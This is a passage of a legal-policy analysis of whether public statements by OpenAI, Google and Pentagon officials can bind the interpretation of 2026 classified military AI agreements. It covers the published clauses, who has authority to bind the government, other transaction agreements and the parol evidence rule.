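# Can AI companies' public statements bind how their military contracts are interpreted?

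## What the companies said and what the contracts are known to say

In 2026 several American AI companies agreed to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, run their models on its classified networks. Neither side has published the agreements in full. The public has a few paragraphs of contract text, some leaked wording, and many explanations from company executives in blog posts, interviews and posts on X. The explanations are often more reassuring than the text, so it matters whether they have legal force and, if they don't, what use they are.

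Soon after OpenAI published a contract excerpt that lets the Department use its system for "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", X user @deredleritt3r asked whether the Department took "applicable law" to mean the law when the contract was signed or the law when the Department acted. Under the second reading, a later, looser statute or policy would widen what the military may do with the system. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered that the company had intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed", but she did not say how the Department read the phrase. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reproduced the exchange in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and concluded that the published wording does not achieve what Mulligan said the company intended.

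Mulligan's reply was a public gloss, meaning an explanation of a contract term that someone speaking for a party gives in public and that the contract itself does not contain. Extrinsic evidence is anything outside the written contract that a party offers to show what it means, such as drafts, emails between negotiators or public statements. If a dispute reaches a court, one side can offer a public gloss as extrinsic evidence, but courts do not always agree to consider it.

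### From the 2025 prototypes to the break with Anthropic

The classified agreements grew out of awards the Department had made the year before. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These were prototype agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Drawing on contract papers it sued to obtain, The Intercept reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies had agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

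Early in 2026 the Department wanted to extend the work to classified networks and have the companies accept an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets it use an AI system for anything the law allows. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to give up two red lines. It would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

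The surveillance dispute was mostly about Americans' location records, browsing histories and financial information, which federal agencies may lawfully buy from data brokers. Anthropic thought the law had not anticipated AI, which can combine these scattered records into a profile of almost anyone. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the Department to accept an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and that the Department refused. According to a New York Times account quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department's signals intelligence agency, use its models on classified material that the agency had gathered under the foreign surveillance statute. But it wanted a legally binding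 promise that its models would not be used on unclassified commercial data, a use that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted it to allow.

The talks collapsed on Friday 27 February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and did so in March. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

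### OpenAI's announcement and the clauses it published

OpenAI reached its own deal on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting that afternoon that the government was willing to write the company's red lines into the contract, according to Goldman (2026), *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, which cites a source at the meeting and a summary of it. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could build its own safety stack, the classifiers, model training and monitoring that a company runs around its model and can use to block requests. He said that if the model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply. A few hours later he announced the agreement on X. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes his post, which said that the Department agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and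 human responsibility for the use of force, and that it "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement".

Jeremy Lewin, a Trump administration official who works on foreign assistance, wrote on X that the Department's contracts refer to "certain existing legal authorities" and include safety mechanisms that both sides had agreed to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He added that OpenAI and xAI had accepted those terms and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. However, people with knowledge of the matter told Field, who wrote The Verge's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, that the Department had not changed its position at all.

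The main public source for the contract's wording is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post of 28 February. It opens with three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scoring. It then reproduces two paragraphs of contract text.

The paragraph on weapons begins with the "all lawful purposes" clause. The use must be consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and a similar condition governs other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. The paragraph ends by citing DoD Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, the Department's own policy on autonomy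 in weapons, and notes that it requires rigorous testing before deployment.

The paragraph on intelligence requires the Department to handle private information in compliance with authorities that include the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978; and Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence collection. The Department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as a police force, and other law.

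OpenAI's red lines differ from its published contract text. The red line on weapons is unconditional, but the clause applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the published text. OpenAI responded that the contract is one of several safeguards. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that its own cleared staff would be involved, and that fully autonomous weapons would need models on "edge" devices, which can include drones. One of Field's sources disputed the last point, saying that much of the computation leading up to a strike can run in the cloud even if the final step does not.

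Critics immediately criticized the surveillance paragraph, and Altman approached Michael to rework it. On 2 March OpenAI added two more sentences of contract text to the blog post. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. Under the other, the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

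That second sentence explains a contract term, much as Mulligan's reply did, but the parties placed it in the agreement. It also covers purchased location and browsing data, which the 28 February text would have left open to use because it protected only "private information", as Axios' *Scoop* noted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the change a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Others distrusted the qualifiers "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies have long treated gathering Americans' data while targeting foreigners as lawful "incidental" collection. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording when Axios saw it, but OpenAI presents it as part of the agreement.

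### Four statements and the text beside them

OpenAI's representatives made dozens of claims about the contract in these few days, four of which are specific enough to test. Three come from the company's blog post, in its original form or in the 2 March update. Spokesperson Kate Waters made the fourth, on bulk data, to The Verge.

| Statement | What OpenAI claimed | Published contract text that bears on it |
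|---|---|---|
| Fixed-law statement (28 February) | The contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so use must meet those standards even if the laws or policies change | "Applicable law"; a weapons directive with its date; statutes with their years. No published text on what happens after a change |
| NSA statement (2 March) | The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service; serving them would take "a new agreement" | None |
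| Bulk-data statement (2 March) | The system cannot collect or analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way" | Limits on "unconstrained monitoring" and, in the added wording, on deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring. Neither uses the spokesperson's terms |
| No-plans assurance (28 February) | The Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it | None that records the assurance |

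The fixed-law statement has drawn the most argument because some of the known contract text comes close to it. When the user on X pressed for the provision that froze the law, Mulligan repeated the clauses already in the blog post, then explained what OpenAI had intended by "applicable law". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Department from changing its policies later. A more cautious analysis in Lawfare said that, without the full agreement, the public cannot tell how the freeze is supposed to work.

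The NSA statement has two versions. According to the blog post, providing services to the intelligence agencies would require a new agreement. Altman wrote on X that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which suggests an amendment to the existing deal and perhaps an easier step. Before either version came out, Mulligan had told Transformer that the contract did not include the NSA's work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that covers intelligence activities. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is also part of the Department, does some of its work under Title 10, which covers the armed forces, so excluding Title 50 work would not exclude that work.

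Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the NSA provision was in the contract. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said such a restriction belongs in the contract, not in a tweet.

Waters repeated the limit on unconstrained monitoring, added that all intelligence activities must comply with existing US law, and presented her bulk-data statement as what this meant "in practical terms". Her paraphrase is broader than the clause in one respect, since the clause does not contain the word "bulk", but it too has loose modifiers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Field that words like "generalized" and "open-ended" fall short of a complete prohibition.

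Waters's colleagues described the limit differently. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the agreement does not permit the collection or analysis of bulk data on Americans, such as location data, browsing data and financial information from data brokers. He could not point to a clause, but said that the interpretation "is shared between both sides". Mulligan conceded to Transformer that "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but maintained that the contract made a prohibition on mass domestic surveillance binding. She did not reply when Transformer asked where it did so. She had also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. In 2021, however, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought bulk smartphone location data and saw no need for a warrant.

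The assurance that the Department had no plans for mass domestic surveillance comes from OpenAI's account of a conversation. The company wrote that the Department's position had been "clear in our interaction", without naming the official who expressed it. It also said the contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance falls outside lawful use, but the contract text it published that day has no sentence to that effect. The 2 March wording comes closer because it directly limits domestic surveillance, though it does not state the Department's view of the law or its plans.

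After the change, a Pentagon official told Axios that it showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Yet Michael had publicly complained that Anthropic wanted to keep the Department away from any public database. Both statements can be sincere if the Department does not consider analyzing public or purchased data to be mass surveillance. That possibility makes it hard to tell what an unwritten assurance about "mass surveillance" covers.

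### Google, the eight companies and OpenAI's later statements

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described it as an amendment to its existing contract and confirmed that the Department would access its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software use a model directly. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes the permission as covering "any lawful government purpose".

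The rest of what is known about Google's wording comes from a leak. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the terms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces them to an anonymous source and notes that the full details are secret. A Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post quotes the reported text, in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the report.

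Google's public statement was close to the leaked sentence. A spokesperson said that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported this remark alongside the no-veto clause. Unlike OpenAI's public statement, Google's promises no more than the reported contract does, and perhaps less, because it describes a shared opinion about what ought to happen. OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

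On 1 May the Department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other detail. Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that Congress had received nothing about the substance of the contracts beyond that phrase, despite earlier requests.

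OpenAI meanwhile restated its position on its work for the Department in firmer terms in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), a statement of principles from 8 July. According to a passage quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company's contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The passage is equally unconditional about surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. In September a spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three restrictions. But the only weapons clause that OpenAI has published still depends on whether some other rule requires human control. Either the signed agreement contains stronger language that OpenAI has not published, or the later statements leave out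 this condition.

### What remains undisclosed

Most of the text that could settle these points is still secret. The government gave The Intercept an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February but redacted its entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one released document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", and that the company and the Department both disowned it as a draft. In September the outlet was still waiting for the correct version and for the papers on the other companies' classified deployments. Mulligan had earlier promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

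Nobody outside the negotiations knows how the "all lawful purposes" clause and OpenAI's control of its safety stack fit together. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by Transformer, asked which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. She said it depends on language the parties have not made public. Altman told staff on 3 March that Hegseth would hold ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, which is hard to reconcile with his remark four days earlier that the government would accept a refusal.

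It is also unclear whether the terms have stayed the same. Warren asked Hegseth whether the language OpenAI had agreed to by 1 May matched that of 28 February, whether all eight companies had identical terms, and whether any of them had received narrower language than the Department offered Anthropic. She requested the full text of each agreement and any changes either side proposed during negotiations.

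## The type of agreement and who has power to change it

How much a company's public explanation of an agreement can matter depends partly on the type of agreement. The Department gets AI models in three ways. It can sign a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules. It can sign an other transaction agreement (OT), which 10 U.S.C. 4022 allows for prototype projects and which the FAR doesn't govern. Or it can buy another contractor's product that already includes the model.

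| | FAR contract | OT | Model inside another contractor's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governs its meaning | FAR clauses and federal contract case law | The negotiated text and general federal contract principles | For the developer, its agreement with the contractor, usually under a state's law |
| Where a dispute goes | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Whatever procedure the parties chose; possibly the Court of Federal Claims | A court or arbitrator, between the two companies |
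| Must the company keep performing? | Usually yes | Only if the agreement requires it | Depends on the companies' agreement |
| Remedies | Mostly money | Whatever the parties negotiated, plus money damages in court | Damages or an injunction against the contractor; normally nothing directly against the Department |

### Contracts under the FAR

The Contract Disputes Act sets the process for disputes over a FAR contract. The company files a claim with the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, and can appeal the decision to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. The claim can ask for an interpretation of a term as well as for money, so a company that thought the Department was misreading "applicable law" could in principle ask for a ruling on the phrase before suffering a loss. However, the company usually has to keep working during the dispute. *Military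 AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that relief tends to arrive later and as money, so the process seldom prevents the use that the company objects to.

When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the vendor's public documents can become contractually binding. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point, and the agency must negotiate for any broader rights. An agency that buys through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, inherits the terms that GSA negotiated and has little power to change them. GSA (2025) used this route to offer ChatGPT Enterprise across the government for $1 per agency.

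A usage policy binds the buyer in these cases because the contract incorporates it, and publishing the policy would not be enough. According to Tillipman's March article, GSA has proposed a clause for civilian agencies that would require vendors to allow use for any lawful government purpose and would bar AI systems from refusing work based on the vendor's policies.

### Other transaction agreements

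Congress created other transaction (OT) authority to let the Defense Department work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. It has since become a main way for the Department to buy software. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTs a default way to buy under the software acquisition pathway, according to *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide from MITRE, a federally funded research organization.

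The FAR and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply to OTs. The Tucker Act, which lets companies sue the United States on a contract in the Court of Federal Claims, does apply, according to slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025). The Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, also applies. It is somewhat uncertain whether the Tucker Act applies, because Congress described OTs as transactions "other than contracts". The better view is that Congress meant to exempt OTs from procurement rules, and that a signed exchange of promises is still a contract for the purposes of a lawsuit.

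The parties to an OT can decide whether to copy the FAR's dispute procedure, whether the company must keep working during a dispute, who may terminate, and whether the Department can order changes on its own. Asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI wrote that "As with any contract, we could terminate it". General contract law does let a party stop performing after a serious enough breach, but the agreement may first require notice, time for the Department to correct the problem, or a dispute process. OpenAI has not published those provisions, so readers can't tell from its answer when or how it could terminate.

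Suing for damages would be difficult too. If the Department used a model for surveillance that the agreement forbade, the people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, and the company might have no financial loss to prove. The Court of Federal Claims also has little power to order the Department to stop. Still, writing a legal limit into the agreement could give the company a contract claim. Tillipman notes that OpenAI generally could not sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the Department had breached its own promise to respect them.

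### Models supplied through another contractor

Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and data platform from the software company Palantir. Anthropic also held its own prototype OT from 2025, so it was using two routes at once, possibly under different terms.

When the Department uses a model built into another company's product, its agreement is with the product's maker, often called an integrator. The developer has a separate commercial agreement with the integrator and usually cannot bring a claim against the government under the integrator's contract. In *United States v. Johnson Controls* (1983), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract cases, held that a subcontractor could not appeal directly under the Contract Disputes Act. A subcontractor normally needs the main contractor to bring the claim for it.

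A limit on use therefore has to appear in both agreements to work as the developer intends. If Palantir had promised Anthropic not to allow some use, but the Department had made no matching promise to Palantir, Anthropic's complaint would be against Palantir. A Pentagon official's public remark about Claude would not supply the missing promise. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reported in April that Anthropic told an appeals court it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified networks. If that is right, Anthropic could not easily enforce the limit itself.

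### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI called its February deal an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without saying what type of agreement it was. Tillipman complained in March that nobody could say which remedies applied without knowing the type. She suspected it was an other transaction (OT) agreement.

The documents released in September support her. The Intercept obtained the 2025 prototype agreements and later amendments to them, including the OpenAI amendment of 27 February for classified networks. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government awards, lists the original OpenAI agreement as a prototype other transaction (OT) agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, beginning on 16 June 2025. OpenAI's classified work therefore appears to be covered by an amended prototype agreement, and the rules in the OT column of the table apply to it.

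The same entry shows that the Department had committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling. The Department has since extended the end date by a year, to June 2027.

The evidence is thinner for the other companies. Google described its April deal as an amendment to an existing contract, which suggests the same structure, and xAI also held a 2025 prototype agreement. The remaining five companies on the Department's 1 May list received none of the 2025 awards, so their classified agreements could be of any type.

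The released papers also show how OpenAI and the Department change their terms. One document, which contains the request for models with "minimal refusal rates", is labelled "P00003", the usual number format for a modification. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the signed version was the one with the refusal language. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said that version was not the final one. OpenAI says it rejected the language before signing.

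Everyone in that argument assumed that the text of the signed contract decides the matter. OpenAI answered that the phrase was missing from the contract it signed, rather than that it had publicly promised to keep its safeguards. The Department's spokesperson likewise said that the phrase was in no active contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's surveillance claims now depend on the wording of 2 March, so it matters whether the parties signed it. The wording postdates the February amendment, it was still unsigned when Axios saw it, and no released document shows a signature. HigherGov's entry was last modified on 31 March, which could equally reflect a later amendment or a clerical update. If the parties signed the wording, it is a contract term and OpenAI's explanation is an interpretation of that term. If they never signed it, OpenAI would have to prove some other way that they reached a binding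 agreement.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman describes military AI policy as "regulation by contract," in which the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons now come less from statutes than from agreements between the Department and individual companies. These agreements bind only the parties, who can rewrite them in a few days. Congress does not debate them, and the public mostly cannot read them.

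She thinks OpenAI's agreement is weak partly because its limits refer to existing law and Department policy, which leaves the Department to decide first what they require. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions instead. A company that disagrees with the Department can start a dispute, but a decision might come months or years after the use. She thinks OpenAI's safety stack may offer more protection than the contract because it can block a use as it happens.

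Her argument still leaves the clauses some value, because a signed limit gives a company a claim for breach that it would otherwise lack. But where a contract is used in place of a regulation, an official's or executive's public explanation can affect how the contract is interpreted only if it relates to a term that people with authority over the contract agreed to.

### Who can bind the government

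In ordinary commerce, a company can be bound by an employee who only seemed to have power to act for it, a rule lawyers call apparent authority. If a firm lets a sales director negotiate contracts and a customer reasonably believes the director can sign them, the firm may have to honor the deal.

Apparent authority does not bind the federal government. An official must have actual authority, meaning power given by a statute, regulation or superior. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Idaho farmers asked a local committee acting for a federal insurance agency whether it could insure spring wheat replanted on land where winter wheat had failed. The committee told them it could, and the agency accepted their application, but a published regulation excluded that wheat. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agency did not have to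 pay, even though the farmers had not known about the regulation, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded their authority.

*Winter v. Cath-dr/Balti Joint Venture* (2007) applied the principle to changes to an existing contract. The Navy had hired the joint venture for a renovation and put a project manager in charge of day-to-day administration. The manager directed extra work, and the joint venture asked for more money. The Federal Circuit held that the manager had no power to change the contract, even though the Navy had made the manager the joint venture's main contact, because the contract reserved that power to the contracting officer.

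Under the FAR, contracting officers sign contracts and modifications, and each has a written warrant setting out the limits of their power. Agreements officers do the same job for OTs. The Department of Defense (2017) guide to OTs defined an administrative agreements officer as someone with authority to administer a prototype agreement. The 2023 edition added advice on officers' warrants and training, according to Federal News Network's *Growth of OTAs, corresponding myths gave DoD plenty of reason to update*.

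### Four people who posted or spoke

Several people have publicly described or announced the Department's position on these agreements, but their power to make or change a term varies widely.

Secretary Pete Hegseth is the most likely to have the necessary authority, since he heads the Department and section 4022 lets him designate officials to carry out prototype projects. But changing an agreement normally requires both parties' consent, usually in writing, so a post from one of them is not enough. For example, in a January memo, Hegseth instructed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The memo did not change Anthropic's existing agreement. Officials had to ask Anthropic to accept the language, and it refused.

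His supply chain threat against Anthropic worked in a similar way. The post of 27 February was an instruction to the Department, which then took formal action, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Secretary's public statements can have large effects, mainly because officials then act on them.

It is less clear whether Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has power to change the agreement. HigherGov attributes OpenAI's award to his office and names the CDAO as the awarding office. He also worked with Altman on the 2 March wording. He may hold delegated power to approve agreements of this kind, but nothing public shows that he does, and seniority or a leading role in negotiations would not give it to him. The project manager in *Winter* dealt with the contractor every day and still could not change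 its contract. If Michael told Altman what a clause meant, the remark might help show what the negotiators understood, but it would not add a clause to the agreement.

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, had no evident power over the military agreements when he posted that they referred to "certain existing legal authorities". His post could not make or change a term, and it has little value as evidence of what the agreements mean unless he took part in the negotiations or had read the text.

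Altman's position is different because the actual authority rule protects only the government. A chief executive can usually commit a company, and a court could hold OpenAI to a promise he made on its behalf, though the contracting party is its subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. But he cannot commit the Department, so his statement that the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles could not create a duty for the Department.

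His words are therefore more likely to hurt his company than help it in a dispute. In March he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman. The Department could quote that remark if OpenAI later claimed a right to block an operation, but OpenAI could not rely in the same way on his more reassuring posts.

The same problem affects the no-plans assurance and the NSA statement, because OpenAI has not named the official behind either one. Without a name, nobody outside can check whether that person had authority. *Merrill* put the risk of this on the private party. (Whether the company could recover because it relied on an assurance is a question of estoppel, which has its own rules.)

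### What the NSA statement would need

An authorized officer would have to sign any new agreement or modification that extended the service to the NSA. The officer who manages the CDAO agreement could sign a modification, but a new agreement might come from a different buying office with its own officers and terms.

OpenAI already had such a second agreement. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal to provide "AI platform training" to the military's cyber operations command. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists it as another prototype OT running for a year from 16 October 2025, so it was active when OpenAI published the NSA statement. Cyber Command is not the NSA, though the two have shared a director, and its agreement does not contradict what OpenAI said. But "our services" covered more than one agreement, and a restriction in the CDAO's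 agreement would not automatically apply to Cyber Command's.

If neither agreement contains the restriction, the Department could also dispute the company's claim that a new signature is needed. It could argue that the existing permission for "all lawful purposes" already covers NSA staff without a modification.

### How an unauthorized statement can become binding

Courts sometimes excuse a missing signature. An official can have implied actual authority when the power to make commitments is an integral part of the job, even if no document says so. The Federal Circuit accepted this in *H. Landau & Co. v. United States* (1989). But the exception is hard to use when the agreement expressly gives the power to someone else, which is why the contractor's argument failed in *Winter*.

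A more promising route is ratification, in which an official with authority later adopts an unauthorized commitment. That official must know the material facts and show acceptance. The court in *Winter* sent the case back for a decision on whether the contracting officer had ratified some of the changes. In *Harbert/Lummus Agrifuels Projects v. United States* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that silence alone does not demonstrate acceptance.

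For the NSA statement, OpenAI would want something like an email in which the agreements officer confirmed the restriction after learning what the other official had promised. An approving post by Hegseth might also help, since he has authority over the whole Department, but it would have to refer to the commitment clearly enough to adopt it, and general praise for the deal would not be enough.

An agency occasionally ratifies a promise by accepting its benefit. In *Silverman v. United States* (1982), a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission who had no contracting power promised to pay for hearing transcripts. The agency kept and used them, and the court held that it had to pay. OpenAI could argue that the Department received its models because of the assurances and then kept using them. The comparison is imperfect because the commission had not paid for the transcripts it used,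 while the Department's signed agreement already entitles it to use the models. Its continued use is therefore weak evidence that it accepted any extra promise.

### How far the rules carry over to OTs

The basic requirement of actual authority almost certainly applies to OTs. *Merrill*, decided in 1947 before the FAR existed, rested on the idea that Congress sets the limits within which officials may act. Congress set such limits for OTs in Section 4022, which names the officials who may carry out prototype projects or lets the Secretary designate them. According to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, the section also requires a written finding for projects expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million. A company that sues on an OT under the Tucker Act must prove that it had a contract with the United States, which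 includes proving that an official with actual authority agreed to it.

The detailed rules on changes are less certain to apply to an OT. *Winter* relied on acquisition regulations and on clauses that let only the contracting officer make changes. An OT has only the clauses the parties wrote. They could have allowed a named program official to approve changes, or agreed that an exchange of emails would be enough. OpenAI's numbered, signed modifications suggest a more formal practice, and a court would probably expect the parties to follow it. But the modifications clause could settle the question, and neither side has published it.

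## The parol evidence rule and integration clauses

Even an official with full authority can make a promise that the government does not have to keep, if the company then signs a written agreement that leaves the promise out. Under the parol evidence rule, earlier or simultaneous statements cannot add to or contradict a contract that the parties meant as their final writing. "Parol" is an old legal word for spoken, but the rule also covers letters, emails and drafts.

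### What the rule bars

The usual statement of the rule is in sections 209 to 216 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that is not itself binding but that federal courts often follow. Section 209 defines an integrated agreement as a writing that is the final expression of at least one term. Under section 210, the agreement is completely integrated if the parties adopted the writing as the complete and exclusive statement of their terms. Otherwise it is partially integrated, meaning the writing settles the terms it contains but may leave out others the parties agreed to.

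Under section 215, neither party may use earlier or simultaneous agreements or negotiations to contradict a term of an integrated writing, whether the integration is complete or partial. Under section 216, a party may use the same kind of evidence to add a consistent term to a partially integrated agreement, but not to a completely integrated one. These rules follow from section 213, under which a final writing cancels earlier promises that conflict with it, and a complete writing also cancels consistent earlier promises within its scope.

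Suppose an agency and a software company agree orally that a model will run only on servers in Virginia and that the company will train the agency's staff every month. They then sign a contract that allows the model to run on any government server and does not mention training. Neither side can enforce the promise about Virginia, because it contradicts the contract. The promise about training does not contradict the contract, so it can be enforced if the contract is partially integrated but not if the contract is completely integrated.

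Section 216 gives two signs that a writing is incomplete: the parties exchanged something of separate value for the missing promise, or people in their position would naturally have left such a promise out. Section 214 still allows evidence of the negotiations for purposes that include deciding whether the writing is integrated at all, working out what its words mean, and proving fraud, duress or mistake.

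The parol evidence rule comes from general contract law, not the FAR, so a court would almost certainly apply it to an OT. The Federal Circuit has applied it outside ordinary purchasing, in a dispute over the use of land.

### How federal courts treat an integration clause

An integration clause, also called a merger clause, states that the written contract is the parties' entire agreement. A drafting guide from the legal publisher LexisNexis compares it to a "silver bullet" that turns a partially integrated agreement into a completely integrated one. Federal courts are slightly more cautious, treating the clause as very strong evidence that the agreement is complete but also looking at how the parties came to sign it.

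In *McAbee Constr., Inc. v. United States* (1996), an Alabama construction company sold the Army Corps of Engineers a five-year right to dump excavated material on its land. The company said the two sides had agreed on a maximum height of 165 feet above sea level. The Corps returned the land at 183 feet. The written agreement set no height limit, and in its integration clause the company acknowledged that no government agent had made any promise beyond the text. The trial court heard evidence about the negotiations anyway and awarded the company $328,000.

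The Federal Circuit reversed. It acknowledged that a writing cannot prove its own completeness, so a court may look at the surrounding circumstances. But it held that a company that has signed an integration clause carries an "extremely heavy burden". The circumstances also hurt McAbee's case. During the talks it had asked for a separate statement of understanding with a height limit, and never got one. The judges thought McAbee should have insisted on changing the clause if the document left out something the parties had agreed.

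They also noted that an integration clause can name outside documents and make them part of the contract, as the clauses in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) did. An AI company could use the same method to bring in its published usage policy or a letter from the Department.

The later *Freedom NY* decision (2003) is closer to the AI agreements because it concerned the Defense Department, an amendment and a reassurance outside the text. Olson, Keisler and colleagues described the case for the government in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which opposed Freedom's request for Supreme Court review. Freedom supplied combat rations to the Defense Logistics Agency. In May 1986 its president, Henry Thomas, signed Modification 25, which released the agency from past claims in return for a higher price and a new delivery schedule. The modification's integration clause called its text the "complete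 and total terms and conditions" of the agreement.

Thomas had also written a letter listing four kinds of help that he said the agency had agreed to provide. He wrote that these understandings were "not appropriate for inclusion" in the modification and asked for confirmation. The contracting officer said he would send the letter to the agency's executive director for approval. Thomas heard no objection, took this as agreement and signed. A day later the director wrote back that the modification contained everything the parties had agreed to.

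The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals sided with Freedom, partly because Thomas would not have signed without the promised help. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that an integration clause creates a strong presumption that the writing is complete. That presumption can be overcome only if the document is "obviously incomplete" or if fraud, mistake or some other ground for setting the contract aside explains the clause. The government won the case and had reason to describe the ruling broadly in its brief, but the brief quotes these passages from the opinion. The court did not reject the Board's finding that Thomas believed he had a deal, but it held that his belief could not outweigh the clause.

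Courts still rely on *McAbee*. Go Syfert, a legal research site, lists more than 600 citations to it, including one by the Federal Circuit in April 2026. Most of the recent citations are for a related principle, that judges give clear contract terms their ordinary meaning.

### Adding a term and explaining one

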